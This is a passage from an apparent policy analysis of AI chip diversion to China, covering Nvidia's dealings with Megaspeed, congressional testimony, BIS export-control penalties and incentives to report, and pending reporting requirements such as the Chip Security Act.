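Nvidia's spokesperson and Teter gave different dates for when the company stopped selling to Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the spokesperson, who told the Financial Times in November 2026 that Nvidia had voluntarily blocked all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, even though BIS had neither listed the company nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter about it. Teter could not recall a June block. He testified that he had ordered one in October 2025, after a team from Nvidia had to leave an inspection unfinished at a Malaysian site, according to *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). The team had heard that Malaysian authorities were doing their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place.

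The joint statement, which came from two departments with access to Nvidia's records, supports the June date. Nvidia may have done both, first adding Megaspeed to an internal list and then ordering a firmer block in October, but nobody at the company has publicly explained it that way.

There are also two accounts of why Nvidia stopped doing business with Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors open certain boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A few months earlier, according to Bloomberg's source, Teter had told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang, a former senior executive at Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang.

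One of the two reasons would be much more useful to an investigator than the other. A customer that hides boxes from its supplier may be hiding an empty data centre, and officials would want to know which boxes, where and on what date. They could learn about bad publicity from a newspaper. Both reasons may have played a part, and a lawyer on the phone to the White House might prefer to give the less alarming one. If so, the official did not get the more useful information.

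In its defence, Nvidia also told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that the answer was no. This is plausible, because BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and investigators sometimes prefer a supplier to carry on so that they can follow the goods, as they did with EG&G's krytrons. No official has said that this was the reason for the government's answer. Nvidia's statement does not fit easily with a ban that had supposedly begun in June, unless it asked the government before then, because telling Bloomberg about the ban would have been a much better defence.

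The chips that arrived in Malaysia in November 2025 came after both possible dates for the block. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers about it. Megaspeed bought mainly through other companies, so a ban that the server makers didn't know about would have stopped few of its purchases. Nvidia's spokesman said that since the ban Commerce had allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but repairs could hardly account for 17,544 new chips. Bloomberg also found that Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, which might have reassured any server maker that checked.

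### Questions to the investigators

Nvidia sought information from the government about Megaspeed as well as providing it. In 2025 Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss an investigation by the Singapore authorities. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS.

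In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case and said that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them, according to a New York Times report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought the contact could taint the case. The newspaper reported that the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and then took over. The two departments' joint statement says only that the Justice Department took the lead after the on-site check of June 2025, in which BIS agents and Singapore police had also interviewed Alice Huang.

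A company whose customer is under investigation has a legitimate reason to ask officials whether it should keep selling to that customer.

The relationship is relevant to reporting whether or not anyone shared secrets. Anyone at Nvidia who wanted to report Megaspeed would have been reporting a customer with a personal connection to the chief executive. Officials who received Nvidia's assurances could not take this conflict of interest into account, because Nvidia had not told them about it.

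### The Entity List and the December testimony

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported. BIS doesn't say in the rule that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It lists "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed and will presume that applications to sell to the seven should be denied. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covered chips made outside the United States, because it left out a footnote that BIS often includes. BIS replied that the listing did cover those chips.

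The decision came 17 months after the date Nvidia gives for its own ban. During that time, a server maker checking the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed on it, even though Nvidia, the server maker's chip supplier, had privately decided the customer was too risky. The delay had little to do with a lack of information. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for failing to list Megaspeed while other departments pushed for it. President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China.

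Members of Congress from both parties then asked what the government had told Nvidia. Senator Tim Scott demanded a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS had sent since January 2025. Representative Gregory Meeks asked why the administration had not shared its national security concerns with the company. If Nvidia received no such letter, its claim that it had no formal warning is accurate. But a request for all its sales records on one customer was still a strong hint that the government was concerned about that customer.

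Jensen Huang said in May 2026 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", two months after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Under oath before the House committees on 1 December, he agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. According to the committee's Republican majority, he also could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had done on the company, or why it had stopped selling. Two days later he gave the Senate the explanation about the boxes. He may have looked into it in between, but his explanation is weaker evidence than one from somebody who took part in the inspections.

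He also told senators that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, The Korea Times reported. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with his earlier denials. He answered that the denials had reflected what he believed.

Testimony by Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, contradicted chief executive Jensen Huang's account of when Huang learned of the ban. Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later". Teter said he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted the decision, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). The House committees released Teter's transcript on 7 December. Representative Brian Mast said Huang had also named Teter as the person with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance. If Huang thought Teter was responsible, and Teter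 thought Huang had approved the ban, officials would have had trouble knowing whom at Nvidia to ask for a definitive answer.

The Megaspeed case had produced no public charges or court filings as of 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Investigations in Singapore and the United States were continuing, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). At the Senate hearing, Jensen Huang promised to cooperate with the investigations and share information about possible diversion. He said Nvidia had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security.

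Teter's interview also covered the H200 chips that Nvidia had sold to China with US approval. Kessler had sent him draft security conditions for the sales in early 2026. Teter passed them to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and took their edits back to the government. He said that more detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms. Nvidia shipped a fairly small number of the chips before the sales stopped. Teter said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the chips had ended up, and he had not started any himself.

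## When does it pay a company to report, and when to stay silent?

A company that suspects a buyer will divert its goods can sell anyway, refuse the order and keep quiet, or refuse it and tell the authorities. Conscience and patriotism no doubt influence the choice, but export officials can't count on them, so it helps to work out what a company interested only in money would do.

### What a fine has to outweigh

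Suppose a sale earns a margin M, the fine for it would be F, and q is the chance that the authorities catch the company and hold it liable. The company expects to gain from selling as long as M is greater than q × F. A $100 million sale at a 50% margin earns $50 million. If the fine is twice the value of the sale, or $200 million, selling becomes unprofitable only when q exceeds 25%. If q is 20%, the company still expects to gain $10 million.

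The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't impose a larger civil fine than that on a single sale of this size. Its *Penalties* page gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. If a court also confiscated the $50 million profit, the break-even chance would drop from 25% to 20%.

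Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", as the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reported. H.R. 5853, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value. A committee approved it 44 to 0 in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In the example, the higher maximum would cut the break-even chance to 12.5%.

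The threshold also depends on the margin. A distributor that earns 5% on the same sale makes only $5 million, so a 2.5% chance of the maximum fine is enough to cancel out its expected profit. But a company that sells directly to a smuggler can charge a premium. A local reseller that buys the chips for $100 million and sells them to a smuggler for $130 million earns $30 million, and the break-even chance rises again to about 12%. If the reseller has no American business or assets, BIS may never collect the fine anyway. This reseller then has the most to gain from staying silent, and it also knows the most about the buyer.

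### Why the seller often escapes

A company pays a fine only if investigators discover the diversion, trace the goods back to the company, and prove that it broke the law. If they have a 40% chance of discovering the diversion, a 50% chance of then tracing the goods, and a 20% chance of then proving a violation, q is only 4%.

The last step is especially hard when the buyer's buyer diverts the goods. BIS can generally fine a company for its own unlicensed export without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. But if the company legally shipped servers to a customer in Singapore and somebody else moved them to China, the case usually depends on what the company knew or had reason to know.

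This gives a company a reason not to ask questions. Suppose a sales manager asks who the end user is, gets an evasive answer and reports it in an email. If the company sells anyway, that email might raise the chance of proving a violation from 20% to 80%, and q from 4% to 16%. If the company refuses because of the answer, it loses $50 million. The rule against "self-blinding" is meant to remove the advantage of not asking, but investigators need evidence that the company deliberately avoided the truth. At a 50% margin, the sale would be worth the risk even with the email on file.

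A smuggling case in Texas shows how a seller can avoid liability even when investigators find the goods. According to The Wire China, businessman Alan Hao Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for about $160 million through a shell company in Houston. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the first batch was for a user in the United States, but it went to Hong Kong by way of Singapore. He said the next order was for an AI company in Thailand, and BIS agents detained part of it in Atlanta in February 2025. Other shipments went to warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with the made-up brand "SANDKYAN".

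Hsu pleaded guilty, and two other men deny the charges against them. The court documents don't suggest that Lenovo took part. Lenovo described the transaction as a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork. That may well be true, but the buyer was a shell company that had named users in two different countries. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. A seller in this position is often better off legally if it believed the customer.

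BIS doesn't always accept that defence. In January 2026 it fined Exyte, a German company, $1.5 million for "causing" 13 transfers of goods within China to a party on the Entity List. Distributors unaffiliated with Exyte had made the transfers (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company*, 2026).

Discovery is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks on users of American goods in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Those checks were spread across 73 countries and everything BIS controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has argued that its investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle, Torres Trade Law reports. The president's 2027 budget request would raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions, which would raise q for every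 company.

### What companies have paid

Most fines have been well below the maximum. The largest that BIS has imposed on its own was $300 million in 2023, on the disk drive maker Seagate, which had sold Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives. Axelrod (2023), then head of export enforcement, told Congress that the case resulted from tougher policies.

| Company | Penalty | Value of the sales | Penalty as a share of sales |
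|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $300 million | Over $1.1 billion | About 27% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $252 million | About $126 million | 200% |
| Bosch, 2026 | $36 million | $72 million | 50% |

The Bosch figures, which also concern sales to Huawei, come from *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026). BIS describes the Applied Materials fine as the statutory maximum, which implies sales of about $126 million.

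A seller with a 50% margin could pay a fine at Seagate's rate on every sale and still make money. At Bosch's rate it would break even. Disk drives and car parts have much lower margins than AI chips, so the companies that paid these fines probably lost money on the sales. The same rates applied to AI chips would probably take some or all of the seller's profit without causing a loss.

The software company Cadence paid more than $140 million in July 2025 to settle parallel criminal and civil cases, $95 million of it to BIS. Its local employees had rerouted sales to a listed Chinese customer through front companies, according to Mondaq's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action*. The company was penalized for what those employees knew and did, so a head office can't assume that a violation known only to a branch won't lead to penalties for the company.

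BIS says penalties, including criminal ones, rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 53 civil cases worth $108 million, but Cadence alone accounts for most of that total. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, an amount that would hardly matter to a large chip company.

### Why refuse a profitable sale?

Scarcity can influence a company's decision more than any fine. When a chipmaker can't meet demand, it doesn't lose the whole margin by refusing one buyer, because it can sell the same chips to another. If the suspicious buyer offers $100 million and an honest one offers $98 million, refusal costs only $2 million, and a 1% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make refusal the better choice. Because demand for its chips exceeds supply, Nvidia should lose little by refusing, though that would change in a glut.

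BIS can also issue an order denying a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking any part in trade covered by US export rules and bars other companies from dealing with it in that trade. In the 2025 fiscal year BIS issued 29 such orders against parties with criminal convictions. It can also issue a temporary order, lasting up to 180 days, without hearing the company first. Nvidia now earns over $100 billion a quarter from data centres, so even a short ban would cost it far more than a fine. But a ban would also hurt the American companies waiting for Nvidia's chips, so the government would be very reluctant to impose one, and the threat is more believable for a small trading company.

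Bad publicity can have similar effects. Leybold, for instance, tightened its controls after years of it. But bad publicity requires somebody to find out, so the odds of damage to a company's reputation are about as low as the odds of a fine.

All these considerations favour refusing a sale, but not necessarily reporting the buyer. A company that has already turned a buyer away gains little by telling BIS and may draw attention to its own earlier sales.

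Competition gives a company a better reason to report. If it refuses an order and a rival fills it, the company loses the sale and the goods are still diverted. When Seagate's competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei in 2020, Seagate kept selling and became Huawei's only supplier, so a competitor had good reason to want BIS to know. Rivals also know the market well enough to tell when a company's sales to a small country make no sense. But a company can use a tip to harass a competitor, and officials have to allow for that motive, as in the case of Asher Karni, where a rival firm was suspected of tipping off US agents.

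### Credit for disclosures and tips

In a voluntary self-disclosure, a company reports its own possible export violation to BIS in return for milder treatment. The report usually identifies the buyer, so it can be useful intelligence on diversion even if it comes too late to stop the shipment.

Disclosing a violation makes financial sense when the reduced fine is less than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught and held liable. Exyte disclosed its violations and paid $1.5 million against a maximum of over $5 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). If the alternative was the maximum, disclosure made financial sense only if Exyte put that chance at about 30% or more. At the 4% chance estimated earlier, a company would stay silent.

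*Should We Voluntarily Self-Disclose?* (Long, 2026) compares outcomes that favour disclosure. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 and the camera maker Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million after disclosing, while Applied Materials, which did not disclose, paid $252.5 million. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the companies had sold different things on very different scales. It also leaves out companies that kept quiet and were never caught, which paid nothing.

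BIS has tried both to make disclosure easier and to raise the penalties for silence. From June 2022 it resolved minor disclosures within 60 days. By April 2023 this had not changed the number of disclosures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*. That month BIS announced that it would treat a company more harshly if it deliberately chose not to disclose a significant violation, as WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy* reported. BIS also offered credit to companies whose tips lead to enforcement against others, which can reduce a later fine even for unrelated conduct.

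Such credit is most valuable to a company that expects to be fined. A company with perfect compliance would have no fine to reduce, so it would benefit only if its report hurt a rival.

BIS later counted nearly 30% more significant disclosures in the twelve months after the changes than in the twelve months before, and nearly 20% more industry tips with leads it could act on, according to WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified*. These are the best figures available on whether incentives affect reporting, and they are encouraging. But BIS did not give the underlying numbers, and companies had many more violations to notice during the same period because of the new controls on Russia.

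In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the disclosure policies into its regulations and changed how it calculates fines. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* traces the changes to memoranda BIS had issued since 2022.

The incentives have since moved in different directions. Under a Justice Department policy of March 2026, prosecutors will presumptively decline to prosecute a company that discloses its violations and meets the policy's other conditions. Export cases previously tended to end in a non-prosecution agreement, which imposes terms on the company, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*. But BIS fined Exyte despite its disclosure and cooperation. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned that companies may prefer to deal with violations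 internally if the government penalises disclosures more aggressively.

Companies also have fewer chances to talk to officials informally. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach slowed in 2026 as fines rose, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also says the Commerce Department engages less with industry. Higher fines may persuade a company to refuse a doubtful order, but it is less likely to call BIS about the order if it knows nobody there.

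### Paying employees to report

An employee may want to report a sale that the company would rather keep quiet about. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fine BIS collects because of their information. On a $200 million fine, that would be $20 million to $60 million.

Employees could report anonymously or through a lawyer, though they might have to identify themselves to get the money. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. An employer that retaliated might have to reinstate the employee and pay double the lost wages. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because many people who witness diversion work in Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

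A reward could raise q considerably. Suppose five employees know about an illegal sale and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports is about 10%. If the prospect of $20 million raises each employee's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one reports rises to 41%. Employees can also supply the emails that prove what the company knew, which is the hardest part of the case to prove.

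But the reward depends on how much BIS collects, so an employee who exposes a large American company could become rich, while one who exposes a Dubai front company with an empty bank account might get nothing. The bill would therefore encourage reports about big suppliers more than reports about the smugglers who deceive them.

The bill would also restrict awards to compliance staff and internal auditors, who generally couldn't claim one for what they learned at work unless they had first reported it internally and waited 120 days. This would give the company a chance to disclose the violation itself, but the chips can be in China long before the 120 days are up. The bill makes exceptions if the employee reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation or that disclosure is needed to prevent significant financial harm.

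The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that a House committee had approved a companion bill in April. The bill was still pending in the House in June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a whistleblower.law page by a law firm that represents whistleblowers and would gain clients from the bill. If the House doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

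In the Texas case, somebody told agents about a warehouse in New Jersey full of Nvidia chips bound for China. Grunewald believes the person did it "out of the goodness of their heart".

### Nvidia under pressure

Until Jensen Huang's testimony in December 2026, Nvidia argued in public that diversion was rare or unimportant. Huang's "no evidence" remark is one example. Another is a company statement that commercial chips threaten national security no more than jetliners and pickup trucks do, quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks on chips. After the Texas arrests, a spokesperson told The Wire China that smuggled chips were no basis for a data centre and that the Chinese military had plenty of domestic chips.

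These arguments have some force for the largest systems. Lennart Heim agreed that schemes like the one in Texas probably couldn't supply the clusters of a hundred thousand or more chips that developers need for frontier models. But he said the chips they do supply might still go to research institutions or military users who run simulations on smaller clusters.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to play down diversion. If it volunteered an estimate of how many chips had been diverted, supporters of tighter controls would cite it. And a company that has publicly said there is no evidence of diversion can't easily send BIS a file of suspicious orders without raising questions about its earlier statements.

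In July 2026 Nvidia took a more costly step. It drew up a list of approved buyers and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, excluding more than half of its previous customers there, according to a Financial Times report based on three unnamed sources and cited in *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026). The excluded companies can reapply if they make changes. Nvidia acted after pressure from Washington, but scarcity presumably made the decision easier, since it could sell the chips elsewhere.

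The list shows that Nvidia could impose stricter conditions than it had before, but not that half of the customers were smugglers, because strict checks also exclude honest companies with poor paperwork. It isn't public whether Nvidia gave BIS the names of the excluded companies or its reasons. If it didn't, the list protects Nvidia more than it helps investigators, and an excluded buyer can still try a reseller that doesn't know about the decision.

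Nvidia's private statements about tracking chips also seem to have differed from its industry's public ones. Representative Bill Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026), but that they "never put anything in writing" (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

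Foster wants the bill to pass, and his account is the only evidence of what Nvidia told him. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But his account is plausible. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts had already agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, the optional software that can estimate a chip's location, although it would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The association also speaks for many companies, and tracking may be harder for some of them than for Nvidia.

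### The industry's objections

The feasibility objection is partly about cost, which is probably manageable for expensive chips. If a data centre buys 200 servers at $300,000 each and an inspection costs $20,000, the inspection adds 0.03% to the $60 million price. Checks on cheap components would cost far more relative to their price, so this argument supports a rule that covers only the most advanced chips. The bill also doesn't require a specific technology, according to its supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Periodic on-site audits could be enough.

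Nvidia has objected more strongly on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and if the US government could use one, a hacker might find it too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that it also opposes backdoors and that nothing in the bill requires them. This answers the objection to kill switches better than the objection to tracking, because any added software can contain mistakes. *Chip Wall*, a law journal note by Shao (2026), also criticises the proposal but allows that it may be well-intentioned.

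Confidentiality is a more awkward problem, because a competitor could use the number of chips in each building to work out how much computing power a company has and how fast it is expanding. Distributors also worry about losing the customers they have to name. Governments could reduce both risks by asking only which country each chip is in, or by having an independent auditor hold the records and report only discrepancies. But investigators often need names and addresses, so suppliers can withhold only so much and still provide useful intelligence.

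Chip companies also fear that customers who dislike disclosure will buy from foreign rivals, and Tim Teter's testimony about the H200 terms reflected a similar concern. In 2026, the Chinese government told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, and an expert interviewed by the research firm Kharon expected this to make it harder to get information from those businesses.

A rule that applied to every American supplier would keep them from losing customers to one another. Customers could still switch to Huawei, but while Nvidia's chips are scarce, other buyers will take the chips they turn down. Losing customers to foreign suppliers would become a more serious problem if foreign chips caught up in quality and quantity, because honest buyers could then avoid the checks as easily as smugglers.

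## What must AI chip suppliers tell the US government, now and under pending law?

An AI chip supplier applying for permission to sell must tell the US government a good deal about the buyer. It must report much less after delivery, and it need not tell anyone about suspicious enquiries it turns down. A November 2026 rule greatly increased the number of sales that need permission, and Congress is considering a bill that could add obligations after delivery.

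### Applications, records and corrections

BIS asks some of its most detailed questions about licensed sales to China. Under the January 2026 rule that covers chips like the H200, an applicant must give BIS a list of remote end users who are based in, or have an ultimate parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the application. The rule as published in the Federal Register (2026) also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The laboratory can detect mislabelled chips but can't tell who will rent them, so BIS still depends on the applicant's list.

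Exporters must also keep records of controlled sales for five years and produce them when BIS asks. These records help only once officials know whose to request, as when they asked Nvidia about Megaspeed.

The duty to correct earlier statements to BIS comes closest to compulsory reporting of diversion. The export rules treat whatever a company tells BIS as a continuing statement, so the company must notify BIS immediately if it learns that a material fact has changed. If a server vendor names a Malaysian data centre in its licence application and later learns that the machines went to Shenzhen, it must tell BIS. The duty covers much less for a vendor that needed no licence, because that vendor has told the government much less.

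In May 2025 BIS also published guidance on preventing the diversion of AI chips. Its warning signs include a data centre that can't show it has the power and cooling to run the chips. If a supplier ignores a warning sign, that can count as evidence that it "knew" about a diversion, as with BIS's other red flags, but the supplier doesn't have to report the customer.

### The foundry rule

When TSMC made the Sophgo chips that probably went to Huawei, no rule required it to prove what they were for. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule requiring such proof, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which applies to foundries and to companies that package and test chips for others. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes it as a broader licence requirement for both.

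The rule presumes that any advanced logic chip a foundry makes is an AI chip for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer counts as "authorized", which broadly means it is headquartered in Taiwan or an allied country. Otherwise the foundry or a trusted packaging company has to confirm that the chip is too simple to be a powerful AI processor, which originally meant that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also report to BIS on their business with authorized designers.

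Even if TSMC suspected nothing when it filled Sophgo's order, this rule would have required it to show that the chips were harmless or apply for a licence. The rule is weaker against a designer secretly working for Huawei from an allied country, because the foundry would initially trust that designer.

It is less clear how firmly BIS has enforced the rule. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks, apparently this one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. That suggests BIS had been lax. But BIS tightened the same provisions in November, which suggests it did not mean to abandon them. According to Morrison Foerster, some ways to overcome the presumption now depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

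### Licences for five countries, and for renting to China

The November changes are part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a rule that BIS has to enforce.

Sellers need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the seller files reports instead. BIS should therefore learn about every lawful sale to these countries from either a licence application or a report. Previously, the only record of many such sales was an export declaration.

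The requirement also covers resale. If a distributor in Singapore sells 200 servers to a data centre in Malaysia, the distributor itself may need a licence, and would have to tell BIS about a customer whose name it might otherwise keep from Nvidia.

The other part concerns who uses the chips, and it applies worldwide. BIS said in an advisory opinion in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian operator could therefore rent computing power to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy the chips. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

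"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If the Malaysian operator has 1,600 H200s, renting half of them to a Chinese developer would put it over the threshold, but renting out 700 would not. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among their own sites, because BIS adds up the performance of data centres that share work over a network. But a developer that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at all three, and none of the operators would need to know about the others.

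Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, because a tenant with a Singapore address may be owned through a parent company by a firm in Shanghai. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. That exemption makes sense for a large retailer, but other tenants could falsely claim it, because an operator can't easily tell from a contract whether the chips are used for a recommender system or to train a language model.

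The duty can also start after delivery. An operator that had no Chinese customers at delivery needs a licence if it takes on a large one a year later, even if it had no part in the original export. The chipmaker and the server vendor may know nothing about the new customer, so BIS depends on the operator to come forward.

Operators that were already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". To apply, an operator has to disclose that it has such customers. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were legal, so applying could amount to admitting a violation. But an operator that doesn't apply may find it hard to buy new chips, so one that plans to expand has more reason to apply than one that has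 all the chips it needs.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipments

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told the companies that build servers around its chips to halt deliveries to Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). The reports did not mention Brazil.

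Nvidia did not explain the halt publicly. The newspaper's sources said that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) gave the same reason. This is plausible, because most non-American buyers in the four countries now need a licence, and a seller that guesses wrong about a tenant's parent company risks a violation. Nvidia also loses little by waiting while chips are scarce.

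*Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that an executive told the Financial Times there was no guidance on how to apply. It also says that cloud providers in the region have 90 days to prove that their end users are not restricted companies. The rule sets that deadline only for data centres that already supply significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies and similar customers. If cloud providers are going by the broader version, some are preparing for a deadline that doesn't apply to them.

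The halt also shows how much control Nvidia has over sales it doesn't make itself. The server makers knew about the halt within days, whereas Nvidia may never have told them about its ban on Megaspeed. But because the halt applied to everyone, BIS can't tell from it which customers Nvidia or Dell distrusted. BIS would have to ask the companies, or Congress would have to require them to disclose it.

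### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga's original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, would have required it. So would the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025 with the same reporting clause. Within 180 days, Commerce would have to oblige anyone with a licence or other authorisation to report "promptly" if they obtained credible information about any of the following:

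- a chip is somewhere other than the location in the application
- someone has diverted it to a different user
- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or deceiving its location check

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) no longer guarantees a duty to report. It would require Commerce to write a final rule within a year, which "may include" a reporting requirement.

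| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty to report? | Yes | Only if Commerce includes one |
| What triggers a report? | Credible information about relocation, diversion or tampering | A check that fails to confirm the chip has not illegally gone to a destination of concern |
| Who reports? | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Commerce decides |
| Who must supply data for a record of chips and end users? | The same holders, if Commerce asks | Anyone from the designer to the distributor, if Commerce asks |
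| Which checks count? | Location verification | On-site audits, attestations, location signals or other methods |
| When do the main requirements start? | Within 180 days | Within a year |
| Can Commerce waive them? | No | Yes, after notifying Congress |

The amendment has weaker reporting requirements than the 2025 bill but would let Commerce collect data from more parties for its chip record. Both texts would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Under the 2025 bill, Commerce could demand the data only from those with a licence or other authorisation. The amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. Commerce could ask the local reseller for its customer's name and the data centre's security company for a server count, then compare their answers with Nvidia's, so a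 diverter would have to make all of these accounts agree.

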